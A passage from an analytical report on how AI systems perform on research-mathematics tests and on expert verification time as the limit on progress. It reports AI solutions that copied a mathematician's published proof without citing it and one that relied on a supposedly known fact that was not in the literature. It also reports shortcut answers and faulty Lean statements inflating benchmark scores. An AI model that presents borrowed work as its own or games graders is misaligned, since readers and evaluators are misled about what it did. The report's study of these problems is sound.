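The decisive error can be small, as in Problem 5, which is to determine whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-term pattern. ChatGPT cited a published result as holding everywhere, but it holds only almost everywhere, which means there may be exceptions that are negligible in a precise mathematical sense. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. ProofCouncil solved the problem by a new route and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

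Other solutions used earlier work without crediting it. Problem 2, by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of a question about Möbius bands that he had already solved in print. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels (B, T, D and H), but did not cite it. Moonshot also reproduced his arguments, and its bibliography cited others but not him. One referee, who had written the missing paper, called that omission "pretty shocking". The editors noted that a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for borrowing as ProofCouncil did. But both solutions received a verdict of minor revisions because the mathematics was correct.

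Even correct proofs could be slow to read. One referee found Moonshot's solution to problem 6 technically almost flawless, but warned that its unmotivated, interleaved arguments made it quite difficult to check line by line. The solutions to problems 2 and 7 lacked the diagrams that mathematicians in those areas expect.

The referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgments. According to the editors' summaries, the referees' disagreements were mostly about how serious a fault was. On ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1, one referee wanted minor revisions and the other saw essentially no flaw. All three referees recommended major revisions for ChatGPT's answer to problem 10, but one thought it was close to a rejection.

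ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 caused a longer debate. It depended on a supposedly known fact about matroids, structures that generalise independence in algebra. One of its citations proved only a special case, another was irrelevant, and the referees found that the fact was not in the literature. They thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time on ideas for proving it, which is research rather than grading. The editors eventually chose rejection over major revisions. A count of verdicts does not distinguish this case from Momus's attempt at problem 4, which had two false inequalities on its first page.

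### About 12 expert hours per solution

First Proof does not report how many hours the referees worked, but the schedule allows a rough estimate. Thirty referees working two eight-hour days each would have spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours on each of the 39 solutions. With two or three referees per solution, each report would have taken four to six hours. The referees' time was very probably worth more than the roughly $9,100 spent on computing.

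The estimate of 480 hours could be too high or too low. Referees may have spent well under 480 hours reading, since a two-day meeting also includes meals, conversation and instructions. But some may have worked in the evenings, and the editors continued until 8 June. The estimate also excludes time spent by the experts who had refereed the human proofs before the test and by the authors who gave quick opinions on the AI solutions.

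For an open problem, 12 hours is more likely to be too low than too high. First Proof's referees could compare each submission with a human solution. Momus argued that the answer to problem 1 was no, but the human solution proved that it was yes, so the referees knew the argument contained an error. On an open problem, a referee would have had to find the false step without knowing that there was one. The 12-page limit also kept the reading manageable.

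The authors recorded how long their own solutions had taken, so checking can be compared with solving. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months of serious effort solving problem 6, and problem 5 took its authors four to five weeks. Reading a solution to either problem was clearly much quicker than finding one.

For the easier problems, checking one candidate solution may take less time than solving the problem, but checking several can take longer. Guth estimates that problem 4 took him two weeks at about a third of his working time, or perhaps 27 hours. At the average of 12 hours each, checking the four AI solutions would have taken about 49 hours, and all four failed. Solving problem 7 took only three or four hours in total, most of it spent trying to prove a false statement before finding a counterexample. Checking four solutions to that problem may well have taken longer.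 The average surely overstates the time for some of these solutions, since a referee can quickly reject one with two false inequalities on its first page.

At 12 hours each, checking the 27 candidates that reached Google DeepMind's domain experts would have taken about 330 hours, and checking all 212 would have taken about 2,600. The real numbers were probably much lower, because many of the Erdős solutions were simple. But the difference between the two totals shows why the team accepted hasty judgments from non-experts in the first stage.

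### The third batch

First Proof (2026) published the results of its third batch on 14 October. Thirty reviewers had met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade five AI systems on ten new problems, whose human proofs ran to at most 12 pages. Each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with poor citations no longer had to receive the same grade as one with a small error.

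Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Withholding an answer scored zero, better than submitting a bad one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, an academic harness called MerLean solved four, and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, which used the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

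First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in the second batch than in June. That gives ProofCouncil seven, but its published verdicts show six passes and a missing answer to problem 6. The comparison is only approximate because the problems and the marking scheme changed between batches. Costs also fell, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for OpenAI's model.

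Siege submitted answers to only five of the ten problems, which left the reviewers five fewer solutions to read. Three of its answers were correct. Every solution Humanize submitted contained major errors. If Humanize answered all ten problems, as the published scores suggest, the reviewers had 45 solutions to read, and two eight-hour days would give about 11 hours per solution. This figure does not independently confirm the June estimate, because both assume the same working day. On that assumption, checking Humanize's incorrect solutions took more than 100 hours of expert time, unless the reviewers dismissed them faster than the rest.

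The third batch also shows how much expert time fewer errors can save. In June, referees spent 480 hours and confirmed 17 acceptable solutions, or about 28 hours for each. In October, referees confirmed 23 in the same number of hours, or about 21 hours for each. If every solution had been correct, the figure would still have been about 11 hours, because referees have to read correct solutions too. Reducing it further would require solutions that are quicker to read or better tools for referees.

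Readability was still a weak point in October. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of its ten were correct. The reviewers found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's. First Proof plans a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027, with separate tests for freely downloadable models and for the leading companies' systems.

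## When does expert time, rather than compute, limit progress?

First Proof's referees could read every solution because the organisers had fixed the number of problems and systems in advance. Outside such a test, AI systems can keep producing candidate answers as long as someone pays for the computing. Expert time then limits progress if the answers arrive faster than experts can check them.

### Throughput and backlog

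Four quantities are enough for a simple model:

- G is the number of candidate answers that AI systems produce in a month.
- H is the number of hours that qualified experts can spend on checking in a month.
- h is the number of expert hours that one check takes.
- p is the fraction of candidates that are correct.

Experts can complete at most H/h checks a month, so the number of confirmed results a month is

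p × min(G, H/h),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. When G is larger than H/h, the backlog of unchecked answers grows by G − H/h every month.

Suppose the experts in a field have 480 hours a month, each check takes 12 hours (roughly the First Proof figures) and 40% of candidates are correct. The experts can check 40 candidates a month. If AI systems produce 20, the experts confirm 8 and have time left over. If the systems produce 40, the experts confirm 16, and raising output to 100 leaves that number unchanged while adding 60 candidates to the backlog every month. After a year 720 would be waiting, which is 18 months of work even if no new ones arrived.

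Below 40 candidates a month, each additional candidate adds 0.4 confirmed results on average, and more expert time adds nothing. Above 40, only more expert time helps, and each additional hour adds an average of p/h, or 1/30, of a confirmed result.

Past that point, more computing helps only if it raises p or lowers h. A developer could spend the budget for 100 quick answers on 40 careful ones, or have the AI system rewrite each proof to make it easier to follow. Doubling p to 80% or halving h would double the confirmed results to 32 a month. But more computing could also reduce confirmed results. If raising output from 40 to 100 added weaker answers and lowered p to 30%, experts who picked candidates at random would confirm 12 results a month instead of 16.

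The formula's least realistic assumption is that experts are interchangeable. A graph theorist's free time does not help with a backlog in algebraic geometry, so each field has its own G and H, and one field's experts can be idle while another's are years behind. According to DeMillo and Lipton, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics. Refereeing the unverified half at 12 hours each would take about 4,300 hours, or nine meetings the size of First Proof's. OpenAI could easily afford the cost, about $430,000 at $100 an hour, but finding qualified, willing referees in all seventeen branches would be much harder.

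### The costliest input and the scarcest

The scarcest input limits output, even when another input accounts for most of the cost. Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems is an example.

The run's 700 attempts gave 200 gradable candidates and 13 useful answers, or about 54 attempts and 15 checks per useful answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include published solutions that the system only located. This does not affect the comparison between attempts and checks, since counting only the five apparently new answers would raise both per-answer figures by the same factor.

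Let a be the price of one attempt and w the value of one expert hour. Computing costs more than checking when 700a is greater than 200hw, which means when

h < 3.5a/w.

At $300 per attempt and $100 per expert hour, computing costs more than expert checking unless each check takes more than 10.5 hours. At $3 per attempt, the threshold falls to about 6 minutes. The table gives the bill for the whole run if each check took one hour or 12 hours.

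| Price per attempt | Computing, 700 attempts | Checking, 200 candidates at 1 hour | Checking, 200 candidates at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $210,000 | $20,000 | $240,000 |
| $3 | $2,100 | $20,000 | $240,000 |

These prices are illustrative, not what Google DeepMind paid. The $300 is the budget per problem in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Costs in First Proof covered a similar range. ProofCouncil cost about $320 per problem in June, and OpenAI's model cost about $3.60 in October. Valuing expert time at less than $100 an hour raises both thresholds. At the $69.25 an hour that Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe use for an American reviewer in *A billion-dollar donation*, the thresholds would be about 15 hours and about 9 minutes, respectively.

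Expert time can limit progress even when it costs less than computing. If an attempt costs $300 and a check takes two hours, checking 200 candidates costs $40,000, compared with $210,000 for computing. But if only five people are qualified and each can spare eight hours a month, they can check 20 candidates a month and will need ten months to finish. A second run would cost another $210,000 without adding any confirmed answers during those ten months.

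Conversely, expert time can be the largest cost without being scarce. At $3 per attempt, the same two-hour checks would make up 95% of the bill. But if several hundred graduate students could do them competently, an organiser with $40,000 could have them all done within a week, and more money would buy more checking.

### Why the supply of experts grows slowly

It takes years to train someone to referee research, and a doctorate is usually only the start. Paying existing specialists can shift their hours from other work to checking, but it cannot produce new specialists within a year. Some of the Erdős solutions found by Google DeepMind's system were at the level of graduate exercises, and students become experts partly by working on such problems. If AI systems solve the easier problems first, universities will have to find other ways for students to practise.

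Journal peer review is the largest system for having experts check research, and most of the work is unpaid. Aczel and colleagues estimate that reviewers spent about 130 million hours writing 21.8 million reviews in 2020. The American share of that time was worth over $1.5 billion. These figures are rough because the six hours per review are self-reported and the number of reviews per paper is assumed. The average reviewer completes 4.73 reviews a year, which takes about 28 hours. In that time, a reviewer could finish two checks as long as First Proof's.

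Aczel and colleagues also expect reviewing to become more expensive relative to other things, which economists call cost disease. Machines have made many goods cheaper, but a string quartet still takes four players just as long to perform, so live concerts have become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The same will happen to reviewing unless something reduces the hours it takes.

NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) relays data from ScholarOne, a system that journals use to handle submissions. Since 2018, the pool of reviewers has grown by 54% and the number of invitations has more than doubled, but the share of invitations that reviewers accept has fallen from 43% to 22%. Unless invitations far more than doubled, the larger pool agreed to only slightly more reviews in total.

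Silverchair, the company that runs ScholarOne, says editors now need an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one review, but it questions the common claim that peer review is in crisis. A survey by the physics publisher IOP Publishing also gives reason to doubt that claim. About 47% of respondents received less than one review request a month, only about 3% received more than 11, and 35% of early-career researchers said they had time to review more than they were asked to. Part of the shortage may therefore come from editors asking the same well-known people. Inviting a wider range of people would raise H quickly, though it would help least in fields where hardly anyone is qualified.

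Checking also does little for an expert's career. Neyazi, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, reports that universities still largely overlook reviewing when they decide on promotion and tenure, which gives scholars little reason to accept invitations or write thorough reviews.

In mathematics, most of the credit goes to whoever first claims a theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes how he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, after leaving academia to found a machine-learning company. He hoped that a younger mathematician would work out the proof, but later realised that his announcement had removed anyone's incentive to do so. An AI company that announces hundreds of results could have the same effect on a much larger scale, because the attention goes mostly to the company rather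 than to a mathematician who spends weeks confirming one of the proofs.

### The economic argument

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification will become the limiting input across the whole economy. They compare the cost of having an AI system do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. The first cost falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. They write the second as

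w × t / S.

Here w is the value of the checker's time, t is how long an error would take to appear, and S is the checker's accumulated experience. A programming error may appear in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years, during which whoever approved it remains responsible. A larger S lowers the cost because experienced checkers can often foresee the outcome, but they also charge more. If one expert has twice another's experience and charges three times the fee, each check costs 1.5 times as much.

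In Catalini and colleagues' model, handing a task to AI is safe only if the AI is cheaper than a worker and checking its work costs less than someone is willing to pay. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks meet the first condition without meeting the second. They expect firms to use AI for these tasks anyway, because the firm saves money immediately and other people bear much of the cost of undetected errors. Experts then work mainly where mistakes are expensive for whoever hires them, as in medicine or finance. Elsewhere, people check only a sample of the AI's work or none of it.

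In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright applies similar reasoning to research, where laboratories, clinical trials and peer review cannot expand as quickly as AI systems can propose hypotheses. Both arguments are based on the nature of checking, and neither work measures how quickly the resources it requires are changing.

The conclusion of Catalini and colleagues also follows partly from their definitions. Once a machine can carry out a check, such as running a software test, they count it as part of execution rather than verification. Human verification, as they define it, therefore consists of the checks that machines cannot yet do, and it will look scarce no matter how many checks machines take over. Their argument does not settle how much of the work will remain for people.

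They place new mathematical proofs among the easy cases because a reader can confirm that a proof is right without knowing how the AI system found it. Proofs in a formal language fit that category much better than proofs in prose, which took First Proof's referees about 12 hours each to check.

### What could loosen the limit

AI systems may come to make fewer mistakes. If 100 of Google DeepMind's 200 gradable responses had been useful, instead of 13, the same number of checks would have confirmed nearly eight times as many answers. Even if every answer were right, the experts could confirm at most H/h results a month. But if nearly every answer were right, people might decide that an unchecked one is reliable enough for their purpose.

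Better tools can reduce h. Lean's checker went through the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof within a day, which no number of referees could have done. But a tool speeds up only its own part of the job. Suppose a 12-hour check consists of eight hours on correctness and four on the intended meaning, the literature and the citations. Even a tool that made the correctness work instantaneous would only cut the check to four hours, tripling the number of checks. In the Erdős project, the literature and the intended meaning took longer than correctness, so the gain would have been smaller.

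Programmers already have AI tools that review code, but evidence is mixed on whether these tools reduce reviewers' workload. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed. In the survey, however, those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than those who didn't. The tools may still help, since the most overloaded teams could be the most likely to adopt them, which would hide a benefit.

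Experts could also ignore most candidates and check only the ones that matter. An opinion article, Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, recommends this instead of picking apart every result that AI produces. This would reduce G to the answers worth having, and mathematicians would lose little by leaving hundreds of minor variations on known theorems unread. But someone still has to choose which candidates to check, which takes 33 hours for 200 candidates at ten minutes each. Judging a result's importance also requires knowledge of its field, and the article expects this judgment to become the scarcer resource.

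Expert time limits progress more severely when people want to use an AI system's individual answers than when they want to measure its reliability. To measure reliability, experts can check a random sample. If about half of the answers are right, checking 100 of them gives the true share to within about ten percentage points, whether the system has produced a thousand answers or a million. At 12 hours each, that takes 1,200 expert hours, which is a lot but does not grow with G. Sampling works badly when good answers are rare. A random 50 of Google DeepMind's 200 candidates would have contained about three of the 13 useful ones, too few for a precise estimate, and the other ten would have stayed unread.

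### A test in software

Software companies have used AI to multiply their output, but the number of people who can review it has grown more slowly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

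The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI use explains only part of this increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

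In the formula, G had grown much faster than H. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the company had kept the same review requirements, unreviewed code would have piled up.

It reduced the checking instead. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three such reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment. Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of commented reviews rose to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level. That is close to the growth in the number of reviewers,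 so the amount of careful reading per reviewer changed little, and the rest of the growth in output received less human attention.

The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed flat. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. On these measures, human review was not a hard limit, since the company doubled its output per developer without obvious damage to quality, contrary to a strong version of the bottleneck claim.

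He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower harm. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once reviewers approve more changes without comment. Counting reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending for the tools, and He and colleagues did not measure how much the additional code was worth. Among the changes that people reviewed, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than comparable ones.

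Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The April figure works out to about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, $19 buys less than 12 minutes of it, so reviewing a change carefully could easily cost more than writing it with AI.

Other software projects show a less uniform decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Review fell most among heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls "fleet operators". People reviewed about half of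 their pull requests in early 2024, but later fewer than 30%.

A software company can skip reviews more safely than mathematicians can. Developers run automatic tests before merging a change, users complain when something breaks, and a developer can usually undo the change. Most proposed changes are also good enough to merge, so approving one unread is usually harmless. A false mathematical solution, by contrast, doesn't cause a crash that users would notice. In Google DeepMind's run, 137 of the gradable candidates, more than two-thirds, contained fundamental flaws. Accepting all the gradable candidates unread would have added those false solutions to the literature along with the 13 useful ones.

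## Can tests be built that need no expert grader?

Experts do not have to read an AI system's answers if a computer can grade them. Test designers can choose problems whose answer is an object that a short program can check, such as a formula or a grid of numbers, or they can state each problem in Lean and accept any valid proof or disproof. In both designs, experts still have work to do before and after grading.

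### Answers that a program can check

HorizonMath, the collection that Wang and colleagues assembled, contains 113 problems. Ten already have solutions and are included for calibration. The solver has to produce one of the following:

- An exact formula for a number that the problem defines, often through an integral.
- A construction that beats the best one published so far.
- An object with certain properties that nobody has yet found.

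One of the formula problems comes from a 2024 paper by Daisuke Takahashi on spinors, which are mathematical objects used in quantum physics. The paper contains this integral but gives no formula for its value:

I₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ [(1 + √z)/(1 + z)³] × [2E(z) − (1 − z)K(z)] dz.

Here E and K are standard functions called elliptic integrals. The value is about 1.77425. Solvers see only these few digits, because a longer decimal would make it easier to search for a formula that happens to fit. A system that can run code could still compute more digits for itself. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

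I₀ = Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

To grade such an answer, an AI model first reads the submitted code and rejects it if it uses a forbidden shortcut, such as integrating numerically or storing the decimal value. A program then evaluates the formula and compares the result with a reference value computed from the integral. It accepts the formula if the two agree to 20 digits, or to fewer if the reference value is less precise. GPT-5.4 Pro's formula agreed to 140 digits.

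### Why a numerical match is not a proof

Two different numbers can agree to 20 digits. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from one by less than a trillionth, so the two are identical when rounded to 20 significant digits. A wrong formula that fitted the five visible digits by luck would match another 15 only about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so luck is a minor worry. But the near miss with e^(π√163) has a cause in number theory, and such causes can make a wrong formula agree to many more digits than chance would suggest.

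Wang and colleagues therefore treat an accepted formula as a strong conjecture until someone proves it. For Takahashi's integral, they also derive the formula by rewriting the integral as 2E(1/2) − K(1/2)/2 and applying a known identity. A reader has to follow that derivation to know that the formula is exact.

The AI model that checks answers for shortcuts affects the scores more. It rejected 43 answers from GPT-5.4 Pro that had passed the numerical comparison, and only eight of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers were accepted. A more lenient check could have raised its score from 8 to as many as 51. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check sometimes wrongly accepts or rejects an answer. HorizonMath thus avoids expert grading partly by relying on an AI grader, though checking for shortcuts is a narrower task than judging whether a whole proof is right.

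For some problems, passing the program's check amounts to proof. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible ordered pairs exactly once. Nobody knows whether three squares of order 10 can all be orthogonal to one another. If a system submitted three, a program could check the 60 rows and columns and the 300 ordered pairs in an instant, and passing would settle the question.

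But if no such trio exists, no submission can pass, and a correct proof that none exists would score nothing. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, a similar test, has the same weakness. *OEIS Open* cites Epoch AI's estimate that between 10% and 40% of the FrontierMath problems have no solution of the required kind. If so, even a perfect system could solve only 30 to 45 of 50 problems.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best HorizonMath result, with 13 problems solved. Seven were among the ten with known solutions, and six were among the 103 without. GPT-5.4 Pro had also found three of the six. Domain experts verified all six new results. Four are formulas, and the other two improve published records without showing that the new records are the best possible. One of these two problems required positioning 128 thin triangles of different slopes so that together they covered as little area as possible.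 GPT-5.4 Pro reduced the area from 0.1148 to 0.1091, beating a record set by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system.

### Checking programs that outsiders cannot inspect

HorizonMath's checking programs are public, but those for FrontierMath: Open Problems are private. Each problem needs its own program, which takes considerable work to write. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* explains that selling access to the programs helps pay the mathematicians. Anyone may buy access, but OpenAI is the only customer so far.

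Wang and colleagues object that this makes results hard to reproduce, because outsiders must pay to check a solution. In practice the barrier is lower, since Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) invites people to email a solution and offers to run the program for them. But the sender cannot check the program for mistakes, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Publishing the code would let outsiders find such faults, but it would also make it easier for developers to tailor a system to the program's weaknesses. The current arrangement gives OpenAI an advantage, because it can test its answers before announcing them and its competitors cannot unless they pay too.

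Epoch AI does not rely entirely on its programs either, since it adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. AI had solved three of the 50 problems by the end of July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Problems stated in Lean

Many conjectures cannot be settled by submitting a single object for checking, as the first problem on Bloom's Erdős list shows. The subsets of {1, 2, 4} add up to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are all different. Continuing to double gives n whole numbers with this property, the largest of which is 2^(n − 1). Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number cannot be made much smaller, meaning that it must always be at least c × 2^n for some fixed c above zero. No single set could refute this, because it could only show that c has to be smaller. A disproof must show that the ratio of the largest number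 to 2^n can be made arbitrarily small.

Lean can check such an argument. The solver receives the conjecture as a Lean statement and has to prove either the statement or its negation, so a false conjecture can still be solved. A checking program confirms that the submission proves exactly the statement or its negation, uses only the permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel.

*OEIS Open* uses 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database. George Tsoukalas and colleagues had earlier collected 2,649 open conjectures from it, asked Google's Gemini model to choose 500 that were interesting but not famous, and used a Gemini-based system to write them in Lean. Eight were excluded for technical reasons. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The average cost per resolved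 conjecture was between $6 and $10. On a random sample of 100 of these conjectures, with the limit raised to $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%, but the sample is too small to show which model is better.

Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references or links. A score of 30% is therefore better evidence of how AI handles neglected questions than of how it handles questions mathematicians have tried hard to answer.

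For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom went through the 652 problems still open on his site and chose the most difficult and interesting. He required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This gave 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which Adamczewski and Bloom tested in a pre-release version, resolved two conjectures, or 3%. The four models that resolved none were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.

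OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. This accidentally gave Astra too large a budget, so the testers counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's actual prices. That excluded its disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, which cost $405.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts it resolved five of the 68:

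| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, so luck is a poor explanation. Without those repeated successes, two problems solved against none would be weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. The results for problems 548 and 571 show how much a single attempt can miss. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved, compared with about $10,000 in the main test.

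This design saves a great deal of expert time because nobody has to read a failed attempt to know that it failed. The five models made 340 attempts in the main test, and refereeing that many written answers at First Proof's 12 hours each would have taken about 4,100 hours.

### Recently solved problems as a substitute

OpenFrontiers mostly avoids the uncertainty of open problems by using ones that were solved recently. Yao and colleagues collected 110 mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, along with 90 that are still open, and stated all 200 in Lean. Two independent checking programs must accept a proof before it counts. If a system proves the opposite of the published answer to a solved problem, the Lean statement is probably faulty, so the organisers set the problem aside for review.

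Without live web access, no system solved more than seven of the 40 previously solved problems in the main comparison, and three problems with short human solutions accounted for most of the successes. Results also depended on whether the software kept a system working after it stopped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically stopped in under a minute and solved nothing, but it solved four problems when the software kept resuming the session. Resuming sessions also raised GPT-6.1-sol's total from two to seven.

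A solved problem stops being a useful test once a model has learned its solution. In 55 of the 110 cases, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics, so newer models from the same company may in effect have seen the answer. After Yao and colleagues removed such cases and those solved before a model's training cutoff, only 15 of the 40 problems remained for OpenAI's models and five for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was released in September 2026.

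### Research questions graded by AI models

OpenProblemBench consists of 82 unsolved problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics. Li and colleagues gave seven AI systems up to 12 hours on each problem and used four AI models, not a program or proof assistant, to grade the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved 14% on average, while the other systems averaged between 2% and 7%.

Astra's score varied with the grader. Two of the four grading models accepted nine of its solutions, another accepted 13 and the fourth accepted 15. Only eight solutions were accepted by all four. Li and colleagues say that independent experts still need to determine whether the solutions are correct and new, so the 14% is provisional, unlike a Lean score.

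The graders could, however, recognise partial progress, which an all-or-nothing check does not measure. GPT-5.6 Sol solved slightly more problems than Kimi-K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, but the graders judged that it had solved the problem or made substantial progress in 63% of reviews, compared with 74% for Kimi-K3 and 73% for Qwen3.8-Max. If these judgments are right, counting only complete solutions changes which system looks best.

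### The work left for experts

Experts are still needed to choose problems worth solving. AI can make a first selection, as it did for HorizonMath, where AI systems searched the web for candidates and human experts narrowed the list. Judging significance is harder to delegate. Bloom had criticised using his whole site as a test, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Epoch AI relied on an editorial board of mathematicians to sort its Open Problems by significance. Bloom, who sits on that board, says that its members' tastes differ widely and that every mathematician will probably wonder why some of the problems are there.

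Someone also has to word each problem so that a computer can grade it. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the Lean statements came from a public library, and software wrote the other 18, which Bloom then checked. Some problems had to be restated. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, is to find the smallest number of colours that can cover the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but the test needs statements that can be proved or disproved, so the problem became three conjectures, one for each value.

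*OEIS Open* had less human review. People had examined the 44 conjectures that an earlier AI system resolved and found no errors in the statements, but nobody rechecked the rest. A second checking program later rejected Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect. It also accepted two solutions that the original program had run out of resources to check, so the model's total fell from 147 to 144. Faulty statements are often easier to prove than the intended ones, which can inflate scores. In OpenFrontiers, AI systems reviewed the statements.

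The status of each problem needs repeated checking. When Yao and colleagues reviewed an earlier version of OpenFrontiers with 90 problems, they removed two from the solved group, one because its answer was already in the literature and the other because its published solution was wrong. They also moved four problems from the open group to the solved group because they had been solved during 2026, including whether ζ(5) is irrational. A separate review rejected five new candidates, mostly because they overlapped with other problems or had a trivial answer as stated. Even so, three of the later runs with web access ended with both programs accepting a proof of a problem still labelled open. In each case the system had found a published solution, so the label was probably out of date.

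Tests with known answers need audits too, but the errors in FrontierMath were in the problems and answers themselves. Even a perfectly worded open problem has to be removed from a test if someone has solved it.

Finally, somebody has to work out what an accepted solution contributes. The first problem that AI solved in FrontierMath: Open Problems was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian had rated it "moderately interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. He now plans to write up the solution. After Astra's successes, Bloom wrote informal explanations of all five proofs and reinterpreted the disproof of problem 1 in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. Lean had accepted six disproofs of problem 74, but its check did not show how they were related.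 Bloom and Adamczewski think the six contain three different arguments, though they call this a superficial first look.

### What automatic checking leaves out

Problems that a computer can grade are not a random sample of open problems. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol did on four selections.

| Test | What the problems are | Graded by | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open, random 100 | Conjectures about number sequences, mostly neglected | Lean | 43% |
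| OpenProblemBench | Research questions in mathematics and theoretical physics | Four AI models | 7% on average |
| HorizonMath, unsolved problems only | Formulas, records and missing objects | Problem-specific programs | 6% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Problems chosen for difficulty and interest | Lean | 0% |

Budgets and software differed between the tests, so the choice of problems does not explain every difference in the results. But the two Lean tests had similar formats, and the model had a larger budget per problem on the one where it scored 0%. Most of the gap between 43% and 0% must therefore come from the choice of problems, so neither figure is a general success rate for open mathematics.

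Requiring answers to be easy to check can also distort comparisons between fields. One of the graders in OpenProblemBench judged that Astra had solved eight of the 36 physics problems but only one of the 46 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this gap partly to how they selected the problems. In mathematics, looking for checkable answers led them to broad, long-standing conjectures, while many of the physics questions asked only for an extension of a particular construction.

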